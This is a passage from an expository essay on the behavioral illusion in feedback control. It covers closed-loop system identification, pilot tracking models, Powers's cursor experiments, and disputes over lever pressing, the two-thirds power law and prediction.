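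A researcher who measures the disturbance can still recover G. The disturbance moves the input, is independent of the noise, and affects the output only through the input, which makes it what statisticians call an instrument. From the two solutions, its covariance with the output is −G var(d)/(1 + GF), and its covariance with the input is var(d)/(1 + GF). Their ratio is −G, however large the noise. Measuring only part of the disturbance gives the same ratio, as long as that part is independent of the rest.

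The table below compares the two methods for G = 30 and F = 1. The last column gives the number of independent observations needed to reduce the instrument's standard error to 10 percent of G.

| Noise in output, relative to disturbance (standard deviations) | Slope of output on input | Ratio using the disturbance as instrument | Observations needed for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −23.8 | −30 | 27 |
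| 1 | −14.5 | −30 | 107 |
| 2 | −5.2 | −30 | 427 |
| 10 | +0.7 | −30 | about 10,700 |

More data will not correct the slope, but it does make the ratio more precise. But the disturbance moves the input by only a thirty-first of its own size, so the standard error is 31 times what it would be if the same system had no effect on its input, and a researcher needs 961 times as many observations to reach the same precision. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, derive the same loss of precision at each frequency. The estimates are poor at the frequencies where control is good. Their variance may even be infinite, because every method the paper analyzes divides by a quantity that may be close to zero.

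Small systematic errors can also distort the estimate. If the input gauge's reading also shifts by 1 percent of the disturbance, perhaps because the experimenter's push bends the gauge's mounting, the ratio gives a gain of 23 instead of 30.

When a system accumulates its corrections, covariances taken at a single moment don't work, because the input hardly correlates with the disturbance at that moment. Engineers instead make the comparison one frequency at a time, which keeps track of delays between signals. They can also use the two-stage method, first estimating how the outside signal moves the input, then using only that predicted part of the input to explain the output.

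Engineers can also identify the system correctly without using the outside signal if they model both the system and the noise. The prediction-error method picks the model that best predicts each output from earlier data. As long as the loop contains some delay, the unpredictable part of the current noise can't have affected the earlier inputs used for the prediction, so it is unrelated to them. Ljung and Forssell's *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (1999) attributes this method's bias to the correlation between the input and the output noise, and shows how to choose a noise model that avoids the bias.

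Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) shows how much the noise model matters. Students receive 10,000 measurements from a feedback loop and can look up the true system. A model with the correct structure for the system but none for the noise gives an estimate very different from the true system. With a suitable noise model, the estimate is very close. Plain spectral analysis at fine resolution produces a sharp peak that the true system doesn't have. The peak comes from noise passing through the feedback, and its reported uncertainty is low, so the usual error bars would not show that it is false.

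In some feedback loops, no method can recover the system's parameters from the data. Gustavsson and colleagues take a process in which the controlled quantity y depends on its own previous value and on the previous control action u, so that y(t) = −a·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1) + noise. The controller sets u = g·y. Substituting gives y(t) = (bg − a)·y(t−1) + noise, so the data determine only bg − a. Every pair of a and b that gives the same bg − a fits equally well, even if the engineer knows g exactly. They solve this by switching between two controllers with different values of g during the experiment, which gives two equations and so determines both a and b.

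To identify the controller, a researcher would do the reverse and change the environment partway through the experiment. This works only if the controller stays the same when its environment changes, which is probably true of a simple thermostat but is not true of pilots.

### Pilots who adapt to the aircraft

Engineers began measuring pilots because they needed to predict how an aircraft and its pilot would behave together. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) recounts that before the Second World War, British researchers doubted this was possible, because a pilot would change methods, perhaps without knowing it, when switching aircraft. Flach's *Control with an Eye for Perception* reports that early investigators still expected to find one fixed function for the human operator that would predict performance with any vehicle.

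They usually used a form of the instrument method. They moved a target or a cursor with a sum of sine waves and examined the pilot's response at those frequencies. They called the pilot's output at all other frequencies the remnant and treated it as noise. Comparing output with displayed error at the injected frequencies gives the pilot's own function, however much noise the pilot adds.

These measurements showed that the function changed with the vehicle. If the control stick sets the vehicle's velocity, the pilot responds in simple proportion to the error. *Approaches to Pilot Modeling*, an engineer's guide, describes this as generally the easiest situation. If the stick sets the vehicle's position, the pilot accumulates the error over time. If it sets the acceleration, the pilot has to anticipate, making sharp, brief stick movements. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarize the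 result by treating the human and the machine as a team.

In each case, the product of the pilot's and vehicle's responses was nearly the same around the crossover frequency, where the loop gain falls to 1. The crossover model, developed by McRuer and his colleagues, approximates the loop gain in that region as the crossover frequency divided by the signal frequency. At a crossover frequency of 2 radians per second, the vehicle completes about 63 percent of a sudden commanded change in half a second.

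Flach remarks that the result should have been obvious in retrospect, because the limits on accuracy and stability apply to the whole loop. To track well without oscillating, a person has to bring the product of the two gains close to this form, whatever the vehicle. An autopilot designed for the same job would probably do the same, so the constancy comes partly from the task. Flach also notes that the model doesn't describe how people control slow processes such as heating plants, where they act in separate, uneven steps.

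Such adaptation strengthens the environment's influence on the data. In a loop where G and F are both 1, halving F steepens the slope of output on disturbance from −0.50 to −0.67 if G stays the same, but to −1.00 if a pilot doubles G to keep the loop gain at 1. If the pilot always restores the same loop gain L, the slope is −L/(1 + L) divided by F, so it is inversely proportional to F even when control is weak. The pilot's gain is then a real property of the pilot in that aircraft, but it won't predict the same pilot's behavior in a different one. To predict that, a researcher would need to know how the pilot adapts.

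### What a randomized experiment on a loop establishes

Suppose an experimenter chooses each disturbance at random and records only the output. Randomization makes the disturbance independent of the noise, so the average change in output per unit of disturbance is a causal effect. It equals −G/(1 + GF), the slope derived in the previous section. This is the total effect, including the loop's response, and it correctly predicts how the system will respond to the next disturbance in the same environment.

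When control is good, the effect depends very little on G. With F = 1, a 2 percent error in the experimenter's value for F is enough to hide a doubling of G from 30 to 60. Randomization doesn't prevent the behavioral illusion, because the estimate is accurate but people are mistaken about what it describes.

If the experimenter also records the input, the random disturbance can serve as the instrument for estimating G, provided the system can't sense the disturbance separately. Among tracking tasks, this condition holds in what Flach calls a compensatory task, where people see only the error, so the disturbance can reach them only through the input. It can fail in a pursuit task, where they see the target and their own cursor separately and can respond to the target's movement directly.

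Suppose a system with a gain of 30 also senses the disturbance and cancels half of it directly. With F = 1, the instrument method would give a gain of 61 instead of 30. The same kind of error would occur with an agent managing servers if it received a message about rising traffic as well as the response time.

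## Tracking experiments with human subjects

In a tracking experiment, a computer program supplies the person's whole environment. The experimenter writes the disturbance and the feedback function, so knows both exactly and can use the loop equations to predict how the person's hand should move. Powers tested his account this way in six experiments. He had tried dozens over three years and chose these six because other people could easily repeat them.

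The subject sat in front of a screen and held a handle that pivoted near the elbow. A short horizontal bar, the cursor, moved up and down over a fixed grid of dots. Sixty times a second, the computer added the angle of the handle to a disturbance and placed the cursor at the total. The disturbance varied randomly but was smoothed so that a full swing up and down took about five seconds or longer. The subject could detect it only by watching the cursor. A typical run lasted a minute, and each run used a different disturbance. Powers first used sine waves, but switched after a critic suggested that his subjects were memorizing them.

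The disturbance was zero at the start of each run, and Powers took the cursor's position during that time as the value the subject was aiming for. He measured this value even when his instructions seemed to specify it, because subjects did not always put the cursor where he intended.

### Holding and moving one cursor

In the first experiment, subjects kept the cursor level with the middle row of dots, typically to within about 2 percent of full scale, and the trace of the handle was a mirror image of the disturbance. In the second, subjects held the cursor just as accurately at another height they chose. The apparatus was identical, so the reference value must have come from the subject.

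In the third experiment, Powers asked subjects to move the cursor in a slow rhythm. With no disturbance, the handle and cursor traced the same pattern, and an onlooker would have taken the rhythm for a regularity in the hand's movements. Once the disturbance began, the cursor kept its rhythm while the handle moved at random. Powers judged this by eye, which he considered good enough for a demonstration but not for serious work. He suggested that behavioral scientists may need statistics so often because they measure actions, which vary with every disturbance, while the regularity is in the results of those actions.

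The handle's correlation with the disturbance was normally negative and larger than .99 in size, while the controlled cursor correlated with either of them at less than .1. These figures are consistent because the disturbance is the cursor's position minus the handle's, so if cursor and handle are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the disturbance add up to 1. A correlation of .99 between handle and disturbance then implies one of .14 between cursor and disturbance, and the .998 that Powers could often reach himself implies .06. As with Kennaway's simulated controller, the correlation between cursor and disturbance is also the ratio of the cursor's spread to the disturbance's. The cursor's spread was therefore roughly 6 to 14 percent of the disturbance's, more than the 3 percent that a loop gain of 30 would leave. That gain applies to a constant disturbance, but these disturbances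 kept moving, and people lag behind a moving disturbance and add noise.

### Changing the environment without the subject noticing

The fourth experiment was about the behavioral illusion itself. Powers repeated the first experiment but made the handle's effect on the cursor a cubic function of its position, Ax + Bx³. He chose A and B so that the effect per unit of distance from center was three times as large at the edge of the handle's range as near the center. With position and effect each measured as a fraction of its maximum, the function is (x + 2x³)/3.

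Canceling a disturbance of 0.1 then takes a handle movement of 0.26, canceling 0.5 takes 0.73, and canceling 1 takes 1. The curve of handle against disturbance is the inverse of the function that Powers had typed into the computer, and most of the 300 data points from a practiced subject lay in a narrow band along this curve. A psychologist who saw only this plot would see a person who reacts strongly to small stimuli and proportionally less to large ones, and might well explain the curve by how the senses work. The cursor still strayed by only about 2 percent, and most subjects noticed nothing different.

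In a harder version of the task, the cubic reversed its slope near the center, so the handle moved the cursor the wrong way there and the feedback became positive. Subjects jumped across this region to the next position where the handle worked normally, and everywhere else they followed the inverse as before. Some complained at first that the handle was broken, but they later did as well as the others.

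Powers also simulated the subject on a computer, and the simulation produced the same behavior whether he made the simulated person linear or nonlinear. This is the article's strongest evidence for the illusion, because two systems with different internal workings gave the same curve.

The match between handle and disturbance follows from the loop equations whenever the cursor stays in place, so it is not a discovery about people in the usual sense. Powers wrote that a reader fully understands each experiment on seeing that an ideal control system could produce no other outcome. The experiments did show that people can hold the cursor to within 2 percent, that they keep doing so when the environment changes, and that they may not notice the change in their own movements.

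Anyone with a web browser can try a version of this in Mindreadings' *Behavioral Illusion*, a demonstration on Marken's website. The player uses the mouse to keep a spider in a box for two short, back-to-back sessions. The mouse has a weak effect on the spider in the first session and a strong one in the second. A graph then plots the player's pushes against the spider's. The line is steep for the first session and shallow for the second, as if the player had become less responsive to the spider, although only the mouse's effect on the spider has changed.

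Players also read in the explanation accompanying the graph that they were equally sensitive to the spider both times. The graph can't show that either, because players may raise their own gain when the mouse responds weakly, as pilots do with aircraft, and this would hardly change the slope.

### Finding the controlled variable among several

In the fifth experiment, the screen showed four cursors side by side, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved all four by equal amounts, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. Powers asked the subject to pick any one cursor and hold it steady.

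To find out which one the subject had picked, he compared how much each cursor moved with how much it should have moved if the subject weren't controlling it. He got the expected variance by adding the variance of the handle's contribution to the variance of the disturbance's contribution, as if the two were unrelated. His stability factor is

S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance).

S is near zero for an uncontrolled cursor, though in short runs it ranged from −1 to +1. For a controlled cursor it was typically between −4 and −9, which means the cursor moved only a fifth to a tenth as much as expected.

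The correlations point the other way:

| Quantity | Can the subject see it? | Size of its correlation with the handle |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance to the controlled cursor | no | above .99 |
| An uncontrolled cursor, or its disturbance | the cursor, but not the disturbance | 0 to .8 |
| The controlled cursor | yes | usually below .1 |

The wide range in the middle row is unsurprising. An uncontrolled cursor is the sum of the handle's effect and an unrelated disturbance. If all the disturbances have the same spread, the handle accounts for half of that cursor's variance, so the two correlate at about .7. The handle's expected correlation with the unrelated disturbance is zero. A one-minute run with such slow disturbances contains only about two dozen independent values, so both correlations vary considerably by chance.

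A researcher who recorded the four cursors and the handle and looked for the cursor most closely related to the hand's movements would therefore choose one of the three that the subject was ignoring. These cursors correlate with the handle because the handle moves them, even though they don't guide it.

Powers then covered cursors with a strip of cardboard. When he covered the controlled cursor, the subject stopped controlling it. Covering any or all of the others changed nothing. Unlike the correlations, this intervention gives the right answer, but it works as a confirmation only because Powers already had a candidate and knew that the subject was controlling something on the screen. If the subject could have switched to another source of the same information, covering the cursor would have had less effect.

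The sixth experiment used the same display, but subjects had to hold some other aspect of it constant. Most were baffled at first, and some needed broad hints. Eventually most found that they could keep two cursors level with each other while both wandered up and down, keep three cursors in a straight line, or keep the angle between three cursors fixed. Powers counted at least 16 things that a subject could control with the handle, but only one at a time. If a subject kept the first and fourth cursors level, a researcher who tested each cursor separately would find that none was under control. The test for the controlled variable can confirm a guess, but researchers have to think of the right variable first.

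Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, later built an animated display on the same principle. They asked 16 undergraduates to control its shape, motion or sequence, using the same means of control for all three.

### What onlookers believe the person is doing

The person in a tracking task knows what they are trying to do, so experimenters can check other people's guesses against that person's actual goal. In the earliest of these studies, a master's thesis supervised by the psychologist Wayne Hershberger, Jordon (1988) showed viewers a screen with an x and an o. An operator used a mouse to hold the x in place against a hidden disturbance, and the o showed the movements of the mouse. After three minutes, viewers answered which letter best represented the operator's behavior.

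Of the viewers who only watched, 87.5 percent chose the o. That fell to 80 percent when the operator let go of the mouse for the second minute. In another experiment, viewers could push either symbol with a joystick. Of these, 70 percent chose the o when the operator worked without a break, and 52.5 percent when the operator paused. The pause and the joystick each gave viewers a crude test for the controlled variable, since they could see what happened to the x when control stopped or when they interfered with it.

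Jordon counted the choice of o as a misperception because the disturbance drove the mouse. That is debatable, since the o showed what the operator's hand was doing, and "behavior" can reasonably mean that. The experiments clearly show that people attend to the action and not to its result, but they are weaker evidence that people misjudge the operator's purpose.

The rubber-band study by Willett and colleagues avoids this problem because it asked viewers what instructions a man had been given. Most failed to work out that he was keeping a knot over a dot, and their guesses included drawing a map of Crete. Once they heard the right answer, 75 percent of the first group and 68 percent of the online group rated it as likely, so most people found the true goal plausible even though it hadn't occurred to them.

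To check that the instruction was enough to explain the scribble, Willett and colleagues modeled the man as two control loops, one for the knot's horizontal position and one for its vertical position. The model had no information about any drawing. It received the other man's recorded pen movements as the disturbance and traced almost the same scribble as the real man, with a correlation of .98 and an error of about 3 percent.

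That fit required reference values slightly to one side of the dot. With the reference exactly on the dot, the error was 7 percent. The researchers concluded that the man was lining up the knot and the dot as they appeared from where he stood. They did not test this separately, but it is a plausible example of how a model of the loop can specify a person's goal more precisely than the instruction he was given.

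In a later experiment, 164 volunteers worked in pairs. One, the actor, used a mouse to keep a dot in the middle of a circle while the other watched. The disturbance was an upside-down mirror image of the word "hello", so the mouse movements that canceled it wrote the word on the screen. Most observers thought the actor was supposed to write "hello", and most actors did not know that they had. According to Medical Xpress (2019), Warren Mansell, one of the rubber-band researchers, described an "almost 100 percent contradiction" between the two groups' answers. Powers's subjects similarly didn't notice that their hands were following a new curve.

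Researchers designed the "hello" disturbance to make the side effect eye-catching, and the rubber-band scribble also looks like a drawing. The error rates therefore don't measure how often people misjudge each other's purposes in daily life, where actions seldom leave such a misleading trace.

### Replications

Tracking results are easy to reproduce, but few people have taken part in the published studies. *An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach* (Parker, 2018) reviewed 13 studies that had fitted a perceptual control model to people's tracking. The studies had 53 participants in total, and in five studies the author was the only participant. Parker counts Powers's 1978 article among these five, although Powers wrote about "most subjects" without giving a number. Only three of the studies tested their models on data they hadn't used for fitting. The correlations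 held up in the one other study that reported them, by Marken and Horth in 2011.

Some studies in Parker's review compared control models with open-loop models, in which the target's position directly causes the hand to move. Bourbon and Powers found that one of their two open-loop models failed when the target's speed became unpredictable. Both failed when a hidden disturbance also moved the cursor, but the control model compensated for it. In a similar comparison by Marken, the control model fitted better in the closed-loop tasks, but the two kinds of model did equally well when people only had to react to a signal.

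In another experiment in the review, by Marken and Powers in 1989, the computer reversed the effect of the handle at intervals. For about half a second after each reversal, the subject kept correcting in the old direction, which drove the cursor away from the target. The subject then reversed the handle movements and regained control. During that half second, feedback was positive, and the cursor's path revealed how the subject turned error into movement. The recovery shows that people change their system function to keep the same goal.

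The largest replication is by Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking*. Twenty adults each used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target in 45 recorded one-minute runs, the last 15 a week after the rest. The researchers fitted a model with four parameters (gain, delay, damping and reference value) to the first 15 runs, then used it to simulate the other 30. The simulated cursor differed from the real one by 2.05 percent of the target's range on the same day and by 1.82 percent a week later.

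Of the four parameters, the gain differed most between people and was the most consistent within each person. Yet when Parker and colleagues simulated someone's tracking with models of the other 19 people, the error rose only to 2.11 percent on the same day and 1.91 percent a week later. This increase is statistically significant but tiny. People differ in how they turn error into movement, but their tracking looks nearly the same when they control well.

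In a tracking task, a close fit between a control model and a person's movements confirms that the person is controlling the cursor, but it is weak evidence for the model's details, such as its gain. The online tracking task in Mindreadings' *Nature of Control* shows players that a control model's mouse movements typically correlate with their own at about .99. But a player who controls the cursor well must produce movements that mirror the disturbance, so the disturbance with its sign reversed would correlate with those movements about as well, without any model of the player.

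Mansell and Huddy (2018), in *The Assessment and Modeling of Perceptual Control*, contrast tracking with the rest of psychology, where a large replication project reproduced only 36 percent of findings. They argue that models of individuals in closed loops can produce results that hold for every person, not only for the group average. The tracking results do have this quality, but mostly because subjects can't succeed at the task by behaving any other way. For the same reason, the small samples do little to weaken the claim that the illusion exists, though they matter much more for any claim about how common it is.

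Several features of these experiments favor high loop gain. The experimenter tells people what to control or asks them to choose, the disturbances are slow, and the subjects have practiced. Parker and colleagues also matched the task to each person by using the fastest of five speeds at which that person's tracking error stayed below 3 percent. None of the 20 people met that standard at the two fastest speeds, and only three did at the middle one. So even in a task designed for control, people control well only over a limited range of speeds.

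*A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory (2020)*, a published review of the same 13 studies, acknowledges that researchers have tested the models under a limited range of conditions and recommends looking for controlled variables in real-world tasks. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to identify the disturbance and the feedback function themselves. Tracking experiments can't show how much of ordinary behavior has a loop gain high enough to produce the illusion, and, as Marken's reaction-time task suggests, some of what psychologists measure may involve hardly any feedback.

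## Disputed cases: lever pressing, curved movement and prediction

Supporters of perceptual control theory also see the behavioral illusion in regularities that other researchers discovered and explained in other ways. Nobody designed a feedback loop in these cases, so people disagree about which variable is under control, and sometimes about whether a strong loop exists.

### Lever pressing for food

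On a fixed-ratio schedule, an animal earns one food pellet for every n presses of a lever. The schedule is the feedback function, because it turns each press into 1/n of a pellet. Powers treated the rate at which pellets arrive as the input. An animal that holds this rate at a reference value r must press at a rate of n × r, so its pressing should double when the experimenter doubles n. Someone who plotted the rate of pressing against n might conclude that the animal had become more motivated, although only the schedule had changed.

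Free food acts as a disturbance. If free pellets arrive at a rate d, the animal has to earn only the rest, so it presses at a rate of n(r − d). Suppose it eats 10 pellets an hour and earning each one takes 20 presses. It should press 200 times an hour without free food, 120 times with 4 free pellets an hour, and not at all with 10. An experimenter who knows r can use the formula to predict the animal's pressing for any ratio and any amount of free food.

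As evidence, Powers cited a 1966 report by Teitelbaum and the general finding that animals press less when food arrives regardless of what they do. For the effect of the ratio, he relied on the experience of experimenters who train animals to press very fast. He gave no figures for either.

Operant psychologists, who study how the consequences of behavior change it, know that pressing increases with the ratio only up to a point. At higher ratios the animal presses more slowly and eventually stops, which they call ratio strain. In a footnote, Powers set extreme schedules aside because excessive effort would introduce a disturbance.

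Part of the trouble is that a higher ratio, n, weakens the loop. The loop gain is G/n, and the loop equations give a pressing rate of nGr/(n + G). The values in the table are based on an assumed r of 10 pellets an hour and an assumed G of 300, meaning that the animal adds 300 presses an hour for each pellet an hour that it is short.

| Presses per pellet | Loop gain | Pellets earned per hour | Presses per hour | Presses per hour under perfect control | Increase in pressing if G rises by 1 percent |
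|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 9.7 | 97 | 100 | 0.03% |
| 30 | 10 | 9.1 | 273 | 300 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 3 | 7.5 | 750 | 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 300 | 1 | 5.0 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2,308 | 10,000 | 0.77% |

The illusion fades as the number of presses per pellet rises. At 10 presses per pellet, the animal's pressing reveals almost nothing about G, but at 1,000 it depends mostly on G.

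But weak control doesn't explain why pressing falls, because the animal presses more in every row of the table. The same is true of any animal whose pressing depends only on its food rate and increases when food runs short. If a higher ratio made such an animal press less, it would earn less food, and the shortage would make it press more, which is a contradiction. Fatigue that grows with the rate of pressing doesn't change this, since an animal that pressed less would be less tired. Effort can lower the rate of pressing only if the animal also responds to the work each pellet takes, which a system that senses only its food rate can't do.

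Economists describe a similar pattern in people's work. A fixed ratio is like a wage of 1/n pellets per press. When pay rises, well-paid people may work fewer hours because they can already afford what they want, while badly paid people may work more because the work is now worth their time. An animal that weighs food against effort or other activities would show both parts of the curve.

Two other well-known findings count against strict control of the food rate. Animals on fixed-ratio schedules usually pause after each pellet and then press at a fairly steady speed until the next one. To keep the food rate constant as the ratio rises, they would have to shorten the pauses, but the pauses get longer. Some animals also keep pressing for food when the same food is freely available beside them, which researchers call contrafreeloading. They may be controlling something besides how much they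 eat.

Powers's analysis is therefore a good approximation at low ratios, where a researcher who reads the curve as a fact about the animal would make the mistake he described. At high ratios, where an animal gets less food and also presses less, the older idea that food maintains pressing fits better. Marken and colleagues describe three kinds of behavioral illusion, which they call the stimulus-response, reinforcement and cognitive illusions. In the reinforcement illusion, food seems to select the behavior that produced it, when in fact the animal is varying its behavior to control the food.

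### Speed and curvature

People slow down around curves when they draw. Catavitello, Ivanenko and colleagues (2016), in *Drawing ellipses in water*, trace the observation to Binet and Courtier, who in 1893 used an Edison pen that burned marks into the paper with sparks at a fixed rate. The marks were closer together where the line curved more.

In 1983 Lacquaniti and colleagues put the relation into a formula. The speed v is proportional to κ^(−1/3), where the curvature κ is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the path at that point. A bend eight times as tight halves the speed. Researchers also call this the two-thirds power law because the exponent is 2/3 for angular speed.

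*Biological kinematics* (Fraser, Di Luca and Cook, 2025) lists studies that report the law in drawing, walking, eye movements, speech, monkeys, fly larvae and bumblebees. It also notes that researchers disagree about the law's origin, with some attributing it to how the brain plans movements and others to the mechanics of the body. Engineers already use the law. For example, *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction* (January 2026) uses it to decide which robot movements count as "biological".

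Marken and Shaffer argued in 2017 that the law is a statistical artifact and an example of the behavioral illusion. They began with a formula from geometry. If a point has coordinates x and y, and dots stand for rates of change, its curvature is κ = |ẋÿ − ẍẏ| / v³. Let D be the quantity above the line, which equals the speed multiplied by the acceleration at right angles to the path. Rearranging the formula gives v = D^(1/3) κ^(−1/3), or in logarithms

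log v = ⅓ log D − ⅓ log κ.

Researchers usually estimate the exponent by fitting a straight line to log v against log κ, without D. Leaving out a relevant variable can distort the slope, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Here the fitted slope is −1/3 + ξ/3, where ξ is the slope of log D against log κ. Marken and Shaffer took −1/3 as the true exponent and attributed any departure from it to the missing D. Their formula predicted the departures exactly, and they concluded that the researchers' method of analysis had forced the law on the data.

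The formula had to predict them exactly, because D equals v³κ. Zago and colleagues replied that this identity holds for every possible movement, including those that break the law, so it can't explain why some movements follow the law. Taylor's *Comments on Marken and Shaffer* (2018) questions the logic of their analysis and adds that, even if the analysis were correct, researchers would still need to explain when the law holds and what determines the exponent.

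The critics are right. Suppose a pen moves around an ellipse at constant speed. Its speed doesn't depend on curvature, so the fitted slope is 0. But D is then proportional to κ, so changes in the two terms of the identity cancel, and the exponent of curvature in the identity is still −1/3. Marken and Shaffer's reasoning would therefore make −1/3 the true exponent even though the pen's speed never changes.

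The exponent −1/3 depends on which variable is treated as omitted. Let E be the sideways acceleration alone, which equals v²κ. Then v = E^(1/2) κ^(−1/2) for every movement, and someone who treated E as the omitted variable would call −1/2 the true exponent. The algebra doesn't determine which variable to choose.

Whether a movement follows the law depends on how D varies. If x and y each swing back and forth at the same frequency, like a weight on a spring, the point can trace an ellipse. D then stays constant, so the movement follows the law exactly. A planet also moves along an ellipse, but it moves faster at the end nearer the sun. The two ends are equally curved, so its speed can't be a function of curvature. Zago and colleagues used planets as a counterexample, and Marken and Shaffer confirmed that planetary orbits don't follow the law.

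In their 2018 rejoinder, Marken and Shaffer answered that regression allows predictors to be correlated with each other. That is true, but D is computed from the speed it is supposed to explain. Their better argument was that the paths of toy helicopters, Frisbees and footballs also fitted the law, so a good fit alone is not enough to establish a biological mechanism.

They also ran an experiment with a real closed loop, in which a person used a mouse to move a cursor in ellipses while the computer added a random disturbance to the cursor's position. In a typical 30-second trial, the exponent relating speed to curvature was −0.30 for the cursor, close to the law's value, and −0.05 for the mouse. On logarithmic scales, curvature accounted for 56 percent of the variance in the cursor's speed and 1 percent in the mouse's. A simple control model reproduced the mouse movements with an average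 correlation of .995 across trials.

This shows that the regularity belongs to the result the person controls and can be absent from the hand movements that produce it, as in Powers's experiment with a rhythmically moving cursor. But a control loop can only make the cursor follow a reference, so the experiment doesn't explain why people choose a reference that slows down in bends. Marken and Shaffer suggested that people may control a perception related to D and hold it constant. That would explain the law, but the law would then reflect a fact about the person and no longer be just an artifact.

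### Noise, water and a robot arm

*Noise and the two-thirds power law*, by Maoz, Portugaly and colleagues, gives independent evidence that the law can arise without any biology. The paper starts from the same identity and calculates the exponent for series of random points. Across 100 simulations of a million points each, the exponent averaged −0.29 in two dimensions, and curvature accounted for 57 percent of the variance in speed. In three dimensions, the figures were −0.35 and 69 percent. Researchers would ordinarily accept either result as confirming the law.

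This is because D and curvature are only weakly related in random data, and the fitted slope differs from −1/3 by only a third of ξ. A ξ between −0.2 and 0.2 gives an exponent between −0.40 and −0.27. Many different movements will therefore appear to follow the law, which helps explain why researchers keep finding it.

Maoz and colleagues also added noise to an ellipse 35 centimeters long and 13 wide, drawn at constant speed. Errors with a standard deviation of about 5 millimeters, half the distance between successive measurements, were enough to make it appear to follow the law. In a bent, three-dimensional version, the usual smoothing brought the exponent back from −0.32 to −0.05 when the errors were independent, but only to −0.27 when successive errors were correlated. They warned researchers to check their measurements for noise but did not conclude that the law in human movement is bogus.

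Other evidence supports that caution. If the law were only a product of the calculation, the exponent for a fixed path shouldn't depend on the surroundings. Catavitello and colleagues asked ten people to draw ellipses in a tank, with and without water, at 1.5 seconds per lap. When people traced the edge of a template on the bottom of the tank, the average exponent was −0.34 in air and −0.29 in water. The template had the same shape, so the difference came from how people moved along it. Water resists a moving hand, and the researchers concluded that forces matter as well as the geometry of the path.

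The exponent also varies systematically with shape. Huh and Sejnowski (2015), in *Spectrum of power laws for curved hand movements*, used the principle that people move as smoothly as possible to derive a set of basic shapes, which volunteers drew with exponents from 0 to −2/3. The speed of arbitrary doodles could also be predicted accurately from their curvature. Tyler et al. (2025), in *Spatiomotor dynamics of hand movements during the drawing of memory guided trajectories*, found that when blind and blindfolded people drew from memory, their speed was nearly independent of curvature in gentle bends but changed much more steeply than the law predicts in tight bends.

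Control loops could produce the power law when a movement is too fast for them to follow. Matić, Valerjev and Gomez-Marin (2021), in *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, built an arm from the kind of control loops Powers had simulated. At high speed its curved movements followed the power law, although it did no planning and nobody had programmed the law into it.

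A likely explanation is that a constant-speed lap of an ellipse combines one slow oscillation with several faster ones, and a sluggish arm follows only the slow one. x and y then move almost like weights on springs, so D is nearly constant. Fraser and colleagues list this kind of filtering by muscles and skeleton among the proposed explanations for the law in people.

If filtering causes the power law, the law is close to the opposite of the illusion Powers described. His illusion depends on control so good that the data no longer reflect the system's own properties, but a law that appears because an arm can't keep up contains information about the arm.

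Marken and colleagues include the power law in their discussion of behavioral illusions. It fits part of their definition, in that researchers may mistake a regularity for evidence of a mechanism. But they also say that the illusion occurs when researchers use open-loop methods on a closed-loop system, and Maoz and colleagues obtained their exponent from random points, with no system involved. Speed and curvature are also two measurements of the same movement, whereas a disturbance and the output that cancels it are separate events joined by a loop. The law's statistical problem is therefore separate from the behavioral illusion, and researchers could make the same mistake with data from open-loop systems.

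### Prediction and control of the present

A person running to catch a flying object could reach it without calculating where it will land, by moving so that the object's image behaves in a certain way and correcting whenever it doesn't. Marken, Shaffer and others studied people chasing toy helicopters and concluded that the runners control, among other things, how fast the helicopter's image rises or falls in their view. Mansell and Landman argued in 2025 that some behavior that people take for prediction is control of a present variable in this way.

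The opposing view is that the brain contains internal models. As Matić and colleagues explain, a forward model estimates the body's current state from a copy of the command to the muscles and from delayed sensory signals. An inverse model computes the command that will produce a desired state. Researchers still debate whether the brain contains either kind of model and whether either is necessary for movement.

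The robot arm shows how much is possible without them. Its lower-level loops controlled the hand's position using joint sensors, with a delay of 5 to 10 milliseconds. The higher-level loops set the reference values for the lower level using a camera and a drawing tablet, with a delay of 180 to 190 milliseconds. Matić and colleagues blocked the wrist, tilted the writing surface, extended the hand with a tool and rotated the camera's view, and the arm adapted each time without reprogramming. It did have the lengths of its segments built in, and used them to calculate the hand's position. Extending the hand made this calculation wrong, and the loops that used the camera compensated for the error.

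Matić and colleagues attribute the robot's limited speed and precision to cheap parts. Delay would also limit both, even with better parts. Kennaway's rule is that the gain of an accumulating controller can't much exceed one divided by the delay, so a delay of 185 milliseconds allows a gain of about 5 per second. A loop with that gain can do little to counteract a disturbance that oscillates more than about once a second.

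Defenders of predictive models can point to systems that do better than their delays should allow, such as the eye's focusing reflex, which Read and colleagues explain by prediction. They can also point to perception. According to Melling et al. (2024), the brain relies more on expectations from an internal model of motion to infer where an object is when information from the senses is less precise. These expectations can make people see things in the wrong place, and the researchers treat such illusions as a way to study prediction.

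A control theorist could reply that a system can allow for a delay using only present signals. Suppose it senses an object's position and speed, and controls the position plus 0.2 times the speed. If the object moves at constant speed, this sum equals its position 0.2 seconds later, so whether to call the sum a prediction or a present variable is a question of terminology.

The two accounts make different predictions when a person could learn the pattern of the target's motion. If the target swings smoothly from side to side once every ten seconds, the sum differs from the target's position 0.2 seconds later by less than 1 percent of the distance from the center of the swing to either end. The difference is up to 20 percent with one swing every two seconds and up to 76 percent with one swing a second. Someone who kept up with the fastest of these targets without lagging, but lagged when the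 movement was irregular, must have learned the pattern. Hiding the target would also test this, since only a person who had learned the pattern could keep turning at the right moments.

Powers answered the critic who suspected his subjects of memorizing by switching from sine waves to random disturbances, but this also removed any pattern they could have learned. The toy helicopters also flew unpredictably. Studies like these show that people can control a variable without predicting what will happen to it, but not how much they rely on prediction when events are regular enough to predict.

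## Attribution applied to a single decision of an agent

The strongest reason to think attribution escapes the behavioral illusion is that anyone with a neural network's weights can calculate its system function directly.

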